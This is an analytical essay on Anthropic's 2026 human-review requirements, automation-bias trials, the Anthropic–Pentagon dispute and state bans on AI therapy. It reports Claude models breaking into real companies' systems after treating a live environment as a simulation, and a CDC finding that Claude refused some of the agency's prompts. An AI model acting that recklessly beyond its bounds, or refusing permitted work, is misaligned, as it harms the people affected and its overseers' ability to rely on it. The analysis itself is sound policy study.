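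A court may not get that far, because the *Terms of Use* send most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account. It is less clear that this binds a dead user's parents. The plaintiffs also have to show that the advice caused the harm. Winters, for example, would need to persuade a court that he would have sought help sooner without ChatGPT. The Oxford trial can't settle that, because its average results from imagined illnesses don't establish what he would have done.

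## Anthropic's requirement of qualified human review

OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be appropriately involved in tailored advice but does not specify what that professional must do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, specifies that a qualified person must review Claude's output before a customer uses it to advise someone or make a decision about them in certain high-risk areas. This review protects the person affected only if the reviewer notices Claude's mistakes, and several recent experiments have measured how often reviewers do.

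### What the reviewer has to do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience in the relevant field to evaluate the output. Where the law requires a licence for the underlying activity, the reviewer must hold one. A doctor must therefore normally review a treatment plan, but an experienced claims handler can review an insurance decision wherever the law lets unlicensed staff decide claims.

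The reviewer must "meaningfully review" the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone passes it on as advice or acts on it. This rules out reviewing decisions only after someone complains, and review by a clerk who can only approve them. But Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully". The policy doesn't set a minimum time per case, require the reviewer to open the original documents, or require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer finds.

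The customer must also clearly disclose the use of AI to the person who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision, but needn't name Claude or Anthropic. A rejected tenant who knows that AI was involved can ask whether a human read the application, though the policy gives the tenant no right to an answer or an appeal.

Eleven areas count as high-risk. Three mainly concern advice: law, medicine, and personal finance, including taxes. The other eight mainly concern decisions: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication, which includes asylum cases. Employment covers even routine decisions such as setting shifts, so a café owner who has Claude choose next week's shifts has to review them and tell the staff that AI was involved. The requirements don't apply if Claude only follows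 a fixed rota rule and makes no judgement about any individual.

General information is also exempt. Claude can explain how tenancy deposits work without a lawyer's review, but telling a particular tenant whether her landlord owes her money counts as legal advice. The policy is less clear when the tenant asks Claude herself. The duties fall on the user, here also the person receiving the advice, and she can't have a lawyer review an answer before she sees it. The rules make sense only for people who pass Claude's advice on to others. Anthropic left that limit implicit, but OpenAI wrote it into its own clause in November.

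### Equipment that Claude controls

The 2026 policy adds separate rules for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. These rules cover vehicles and robots that move among people, machinery that could strike or crush someone, hazardous energy and materials, devices that act on the body, safety systems such as fire alarms, and industrial processes. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) notes that Claude has taken on longer and more independent work over the past year.

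Suppose a clinic connects Claude to a pump that gives a patient a drug. A qualified person, perhaps a nurse, must be able to observe the pump and stop it at any time. If the nurse intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails, the pump must stop or hold a safe state. Holding a safe state matters because stopping some drugs abruptly is dangerous. The pump, or a controller that doesn't depend on Claude's output, must also enforce any limit on the dose.

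This last requirement resembles the narrow credentials that would have protected PocketOS's database, because it works even if Claude is wrong and the nurse is with another patient. It won't stop every error. If the pump allows 1 to 10 milligrams an hour and the patient needs 2, the pump will still accept an instruction to give 9. Only the nurse can catch that mistake, and the policy requires that the nurse be able to watch but doesn't require anyone to watch all the time.

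Most advice has no equivalent safeguard, since no controller can limit how wrong a legal opinion is. Anthropic therefore relies on the reviewer to check advice and decisions.

### Paying a claim and refusing one

The policy waives review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person concerned. Suppose a driver claims $4,000 for damage to her car. The insurer can pay the full amount without review if Claude recommends it, but a qualified person must first review any recommendation to pay $3,000, attach conditions or refuse the claim.

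The exemption covers paying insurance claims, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. It doesn't cover approving a loan or offering a job. The policy doesn't explain why, but a loan can ruin a borrower who can't repay it, and hiring one applicant usually means rejecting others.

The asymmetry assumes that wrongly refusing a claim does more harm than wrongly paying one. Let $q$ be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, $d$ the share of errors the reviewer catches and $L$ the loss from an error. A review that costs $r$ is worthwhile when

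$$q\,d\,L > r.$$

Suppose a review costs $20 and catches half of the errors. A wrong payment costs the insurer $4,000, so reviewing payments is worthwhile only if more than 1% of them are wrong ($20/2{,}000$). A wrong refusal might cost the driver $20,000 if she also loses her job because she can't get to work, so reviewing refusals is worthwhile if more than 0.2% of them are wrong ($20/10{,}000$). If 0.5% of Claude's payments and 0.5% of its refusals are wrong, the insurer should review refusals but not payments, which the policy allows.

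If Claude wrongly paid 5% of claims, reviewing payments would be worthwhile too. The policy reasonably leaves that to the insurer, which loses the money and so has a strong incentive to check. The incentive is reversed for refusals, because an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money.

The assumption is weaker where a wrong approval harms someone else. A fraudster who discovers which claims Claude always approves can keep submitting them, and other customers will eventually pay for the fraud through their premiums. If a treatment programme has only 50 places, admitting the wrong person takes a place from someone who should have had it. A wrong approval can also harm the person who receives it, for example if a benefits agency demands back an overpayment that the family has already spent.

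### From prohibition to review

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required review only for legal, medical and financial advice to consumers. It prohibited automated decisions about people's eligibility for credit, jobs and housing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, moved these decisions into a list of seven high-risk areas where customers could use Claude if a qualified professional reviewed the result. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explained that such decisions can significantly affect people and require expertise.

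Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that from September the requirements would apply only to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. This affected human review less than disclosure, because the 2024 version already limited mandatory review to material for the public and decisions about individuals. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* reproduces the 2025 clause, which required disclosure if a customer presented Claude's output directly to individuals. An applicant whom an employer rejects because of Claude's ranking never sees the ranking, so on a literal reading nobody had to tell the applicant about it.

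The 2026 version closes that gap by requiring disclosure to anyone subject to such a decision. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that the high-risk duties stay the same and the text only clarifies when they apply. That seems to understate the change for the rejected applicant. Anthropic also dropped automatically generated journalism and other published content from the seven areas (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*).

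Anthropic also changed who is responsible for the accuracy of the advice or decision. In 2024 it was the customer's business, and under the current policy it is the qualified person. A usage policy can't settle how a court would divide blame between an insurer and its claims handler, but this one now makes the handler responsible, who may have had no say in adopting Claude or in how many cases to review per hour.

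### Criminal justice

Even with careful human review, customers may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice, including whom to investigate, arrest or charge, what sentence to impose, and whether to grant early release. The 2024 version of this clause prohibited "determinations", which arguably allowed Claude to make suggestions for a judge to consider. Courts and police may still use Claude for legal research. Anthropic can also agree on different restrictions with some government customers, though its limits on military use have led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

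Some evidence supports prohibiting suggestions as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used a model's score to make decisions anchored on it. Their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity in them widened. It also cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier habits, so the effect of a suggestion doesn't always last.

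Prohibiting Claude's use in sentencing but allowing it in asylum decisions is hard to defend on the risk of error alone. An official may use Claude to recommend refusing asylum if a qualified person reviews the recommendation, even though deportation can be worse than a short prison sentence. If review works well enough for asylum, the prohibition on sentencing needs another justification, such as the view that a defendant is entitled to a decision that a human reached unaided.

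### Enforcement

Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and can warn them, slow or limit their access, or cut them off. The 2025 policy allowed it to act if it learned of a violation. Since November, it can act if it only suspects one, as Rijo notes.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Users appealed about 52,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700, or 3% of those appealed. These totals cover all violations, including breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries. They don't count violations of the high-risk rules separately, so they don't show whether Anthropic has ever banned anyone for skipping a review.

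Violations would be hard to find because Anthropic, like OpenAI, can't tell from a customer's requests whether a professional checks the answers. Acting on suspicion helps only a little, because the proof is inside the customer's office. Pressure from the customer's own clients and lawyers may matter more. Cornelißen points out that they can now cite the requirement's explicit wording against the customer.

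### Physicians who saw wrong advice

Even if every customer complied, the reviewers would still have to catch the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, that tested whether physicians catch such errors. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore.

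Half of the physicians received sound recommendations on all six cases. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. Three physicians who didn't know which group was which then graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

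These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the second group also got 90.5% of those right, it must have got about 62% of the other three right to average 76.1%. So the physicians often reached the correct diagnosis despite the wrong advice, but they erred roughly four times as often as with sound advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

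The trial had no group without AI, so it could not separate the effect of seeing misleading advice from the effect of losing good advice in the three cases where the advice was flawed. Half of the recommendations were wrong, a much higher share than in a product people would keep using. Reviewers who almost never see an error may be less alert, as Anthropic's testers seemed to be after 50 permission prompts.

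### Expertise and the form of the advice

Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, as Anthropic's definition of a qualified person assumes, but experts can still be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

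How the model presents its advice can matter about as much as the reviewer's experience. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. A control group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats:

| What the radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
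|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw a list of possibilities were more than twice as likely to adopt the model's wrong first choice, even though a list looks like the most cautious format and doctors are used to thinking in such lists. Perhaps the alternatives made the list look thorough.

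Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only weakly. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), although the format kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this. The benefit may have come mainly from radiologists accepting correct advice more often, which improves accuracy but isn't what Anthropic's rule relies on. GPT-4 made only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, and not always on the same cases, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

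Results from other professions vary. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI and mostly trusted themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the outcome. The last factor is a reason to name a responsible reviewer.

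Evidence from real care is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers checked whether physicians had simply copied the model's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who had the model's help from notes by those who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a serious error, because the researchers didn't plant any.

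### Green's objection

EU law now relies on human oversight of algorithms, as do the 41 policies Ben Green examined in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, yet the policies make flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt. An agency can cite the human overseer when someone questions the algorithm, then blame that person when it fails. He proposed that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

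Green was writing about governments, but Anthropic's history fits part of his argument. Anthropic prohibited automated decisions on credit, jobs and housing in 2023, then permitted them in 2024 with human review as the safeguard. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2023 rule may already have allowed a loan officer to read Claude's assessment and then decide the case. The shift of responsibility from the business to the reviewer fits Green's argument better than the policy change does.

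A defender of the requirement can reply that without it, insurers could let Claude refuse claims with no human review, and that catching some errors is better than catching none. Whether that answers Green depends on what the insurer would otherwise do. Suppose experienced staff working alone would wrongly refuse 30 of 1,000 valid claims, and Claude would wrongly refuse 50. If reviewers follow 30% of Claude's wrong refusals, like the radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis, 15 remain and claimants are better off than with staff alone. If reviewers follow 80%, like some of those who saw a list, 40 remain. The insurer's decisions are then worse than they would be without AI, but it has still complied with the policy if the reviews count as meaningful.

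The reply therefore works only for forms of review that catch enough errors. It helps to have reviewers reach their own decision before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this reduced over-reliance. It is also the most expensive form of review, since the reviewer does the whole job and the insurer saves almost no time. An insurer could reserve it for large claims and a random sample of the rest.

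According to the same summary, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task alone. A claims handler can check a refusal much faster if Claude quotes the exclusion it relied on and links to the page of the repair report that triggered it. This helps the handler catch errors in what Claude cites, but does little to reveal a document that Claude overlooked.

Warnings about particular cases can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a score and traffic light based on the average rating from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the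 advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict the results of coding tasks, the models usually agreed and were usually wrong. A green light on an error the models share could make a reviewer even less likely to look closely.

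A customer can test whether its reviewers catch errors by occasionally adding a known wrong recommendation to their queue and correcting it before it affects anyone. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with images of weapons, and Anthropic did much the same in its experiment with permission prompts. An insurer could use the result as a figure for $d$, and Anthropic could use it to define "meaningfully" in practice.

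## The dispute over Claude in autonomous weapons

Anthropic lets some government customers work under different restrictions from those in its public policy. It waived many of that policy's restrictions for the US military but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a risk to national security.

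### The contract and the Pentagon's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed. The military could, for example, use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and it can't change or shut down a model once it's running on a military system, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

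The restrictions caused little trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

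Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but an officer under attack would not want to depend on reaching the company by phone.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were understandable, but gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms or have Anthropic labeled a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also raised the possibility of getting Claude without the restrictions through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential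 to it.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The following morning, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

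### Different grounds for the two restrictions

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defends the restriction on fully autonomous weapons mainly by arguing that today's best AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He adds that the necessary oversight doesn't exist yet, but accepts that such weapons may prove critical to national defence. On this reasoning, the restriction should lapse once the systems are reliable enough and the oversight is in place. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

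The restriction on surveillance rests on democratic values. Amodei objects even to some surveillance that is legal. For instance, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. More capable models would do this better, so the objection gets stronger as models improve. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but fixing that would not address the main objection. A law against the government buying such records would do more to address it.

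In the threshold rule, the argument about weapons concerns $p$, the chance that the model gets the task right, while the argument about surveillance concerns $K$, a loss that people bear even when the model works perfectly. A developer knows more than others about $p$ for its own model, but has no special authority to decide how large $K$ is for the country. A person can therefore consistently defer to Anthropic on weapons and still think that Congress should settle what surveillance is acceptable, though Anthropic can reply that it is deciding only what it will sell.

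### Evidence on reliability

Amodei's statement gives no error rates and describes no tests. In a January email to the Pentagon, he attributed the proposed restrictions to Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. A developer is usually more believable when it says its product can't do a job, because the admission costs it sales. But Anthropic also described the restrictions as essential to its founding purpose, so it had a reason besides reliability to keep them.

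Suppose an autonomous system selects and attacks 1,000 targets, and 99% of them are correct. The other ten may include civilians or friendly troops. Whether that is acceptable under the threshold rule depends partly on the alternative. If human crews would attack 20 wrong targets in the same conditions, the system would be an improvement. Amodei doesn't make this comparison in his statement, which is the main gap in his argument.

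A model will probably do worse in combat than in trials, though. An enemy who finds a disguise that fools the model can use it everywhere, because every copy will make the same mistake. In Shen's tests of systems that defer uncertain cases, a threshold that kept errors within the limit on one set of questions failed to do so on another, even though nobody was trying to deceive the models.

The published research on models in simulated crises has limited relevance to autonomous weapons. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models run simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These results are a reason not to let a model make a head of state's decisions, but they are weak evidence about whether a model can tell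 a missile launcher from a lorry. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also long out of date.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during the company's own security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A weapon that mistook a real street for a simulated one could kill people before anyone noticed. The tests involved hacking, so they don't give an error rate for targeting, but they support Amodei's claim that current models need supervision when their actions can't be undone.

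### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that a private company should have no veto over a lawful use of force, because commanders already answer to a president whom voters elect and a Congress that makes the laws. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize such a veto.

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon still refused to accept restrictions prohibiting these uses, because it wanted to decide for itself what they covered. For example, if a ship's defences fire automatically at incoming drones and one of the targets turns out to have a pilot, someone has to decide whether that was lethal autonomous warfare.

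It also argues that a supplier with strong views about how the military uses its product is a risk. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an occasion when someone in Anthropic's leadership had questioned a military use of Claude. Media reports linked this to the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

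After Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models, the government backed away from the claim about interference during an operation and then argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgements into the next version. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer also pointed to a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

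This concern is partly reasonable, because training affects what a model refuses and nobody can inspect a model and list everything it will refuse. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, though nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic intended this. Anthropic replies that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before the military uses it. These tests could miss rare or deliberately hidden behaviour, but that risk applies to any developer's model.

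The Pentagon's concern also supports Anthropic's position on weapons. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the Pentagon can't predict what a model will do, that is at least as good a reason not to let the model choose whom to kill as it is to distrust the supplier.

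Anthropic argues that a supplier knows its product's limits and may decline to sell it for a use it can't support. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government. He agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but the lawsuits were about whether the government could go further and exclude Anthropic as a security risk.

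### Conflicting court rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, which different courts review. Anthropic won one case and lost the other:

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
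| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Nothing in the record showed that it had considered less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. The government was also still working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

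The D.C. Circuit appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, but the 2018 law is broader. It covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models was not decisive, because it shapes each new version through training and the military can't keep using old versions forever.

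Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage" and should cover only deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for about two years, and that Michael's memo said the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The majority opinion, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), says that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because Amodei's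 final refusal was also a public statement criticising the Pentagon's demand. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it cites both the contract terms and the publicity.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings in favour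 of the executive since 2018. The court had not yet decided on the request by then, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

The litigation affects whether a developer can afford to say that its model isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, although neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. A smaller company might have accepted the Pentagon's terms even if it had the same doubts about its model.

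### OpenAI's terms

By late February, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes, according to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026). At that point the military could use ChatGPT only for non-sensitive work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would seek the same limits on weapons and surveillance as Anthropic in talks about classified work.

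OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Altman said that the deal included two of OpenAI's safety principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that law and Pentagon policy already reflected both. OpenAI would also add technical safeguards. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the work.

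If OpenAI's limits only restate existing law and policy, they will change whenever the government changes the rules. This fits the Pentagon's view of who should decide, but it doesn't address Amodei's objection to surveillance, since he was worried about practices that are already legal. The limits could also allow weapons uses for which the model is too unreliable, because those uses can still be lawful.

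Unlike Anthropic's contract terms, technical safeguards don't depend entirely on the Pentagon's compliance. But as with monitoring for unreviewed medical advice, it is hard to tell from a request how the reply will be used. A request to identify which of ten photographs shows a missile launcher looks the same whether the reply goes to an analyst or a weapon.

### The Minab school strike

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

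Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). He plausibly didn't know, because Anthropic can't see how the military uses its models, but this also means Anthropic can't rule out that Claude contributed.

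The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public doesn't know whether any software proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, or how long they had to check it. Outdated intelligence could also have misled human planners working without AI.

If a human approved the strike, it would not have broken Anthropic's rule against fully autonomous weapons, even if the reports of over-reliance are correct. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That doesn't show how long each review took, since many people could work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets weeks earlier. But a reviewer with a long queue and little time may approve a machine's suggestions almost automatically, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands. Anthropic's two restrictions didn't require a minimum review time or a fresh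 check of what each building is used for, though a contract could require both.

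## Illinois's ban on therapy by AI

In August 2025 Illinois enacted a law to keep AI out of the whole role of therapist. A law can bind every company that offers a product in a state, including those with no usage policy, whereas Anthropic's contract restrictions could bind only the organisations that signed the contract.

### What the law prohibits

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (House Bill 1806) forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", so a company can't sell a chatbot as a therapist in Illinois, however well the chatbot does in tests.

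The Act also limits how licensed therapists use AI. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, produce treatment plans or recommendations that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved, or detect emotions or mental states. Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress in a professional setting, so a clinic can't have a chatbot comfort clients between appointments, even if a therapist reads every message. The rule on detecting emotions has no exception for human review either, and it probably rules out software that warns a therapist of signs of suicide risk in a client's voice.

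Treatment plans are the only case where a therapist's review affects whether AI can be used. Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025) says therapists can't use AI to make treatment plans, but the text of the law seems to allow a plan that AI drafted and a therapist approved.

Therapists may use AI for support tasks, such as scheduling, billing, keeping therapy notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data on clients' progress. They remain fully responsible for the results. If AI helps with notes from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first be told in writing what the AI is for and agree in writing. Accepting a company's general terms of use doesn't count as agreement.

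The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. For an app with 5,000 users in Illinois, the maximum fine could be $10,000 if the whole service counts as one violation, or $50 million if each user counts separately.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A chatbot can't easily qualify as peer support, because the Act defines this as help from individuals with lived experience. The definition of a licensed professional seems to leave out physicians. That would free psychiatrists from the limits on AI, but a literal reading would also stop them from offering psychotherapy, which the legislature can't have meant.

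### The same conversation under two labels

The Act makes it illegal to sell an app as an AI therapist, but whether it covers general chatbots is unclear. It defines therapy as services provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. That could describe a general chatbot's reply to someone in Chicago who writes about feeling hopeless, but the developer can argue that it sells a general assistant and has never offered anyone therapy.

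The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash, a therapy app, got a message asking them to write to their legislators. The message said the law had banned apps like Ash but left general chatbots free to cause harm. Another company, Earkick, changed its description of its chatbot from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". New wording doesn't make a chatbot's replies safer, but it may stop some users from mistaking them for professional care.

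If people who can no longer use the therapy app Ash turn to a general chatbot, the law has moved the risk to another product without reducing it. Whether they end up worse off depends on which product handles a crisis better, and Ash isn't guaranteed to do so just because it is labelled as a therapy app.

### Nevada and Utah

Nevada's ban took effect a month before Illinois's. Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits AI systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. That wording explicitly leaves a gap for general chatbots. The law also bars a provider from presenting its system as a therapist, counsellor or doctor, or knowingly programming the system to present itself that way. A company could argue that it did neither if its general chatbot played a therapist at a user's request.

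Nevada restricts licensed therapists more than Illinois does, allowing them to use AI only for administrative support and requiring them to check the accuracy of any notes it produces. Nevada's public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker.

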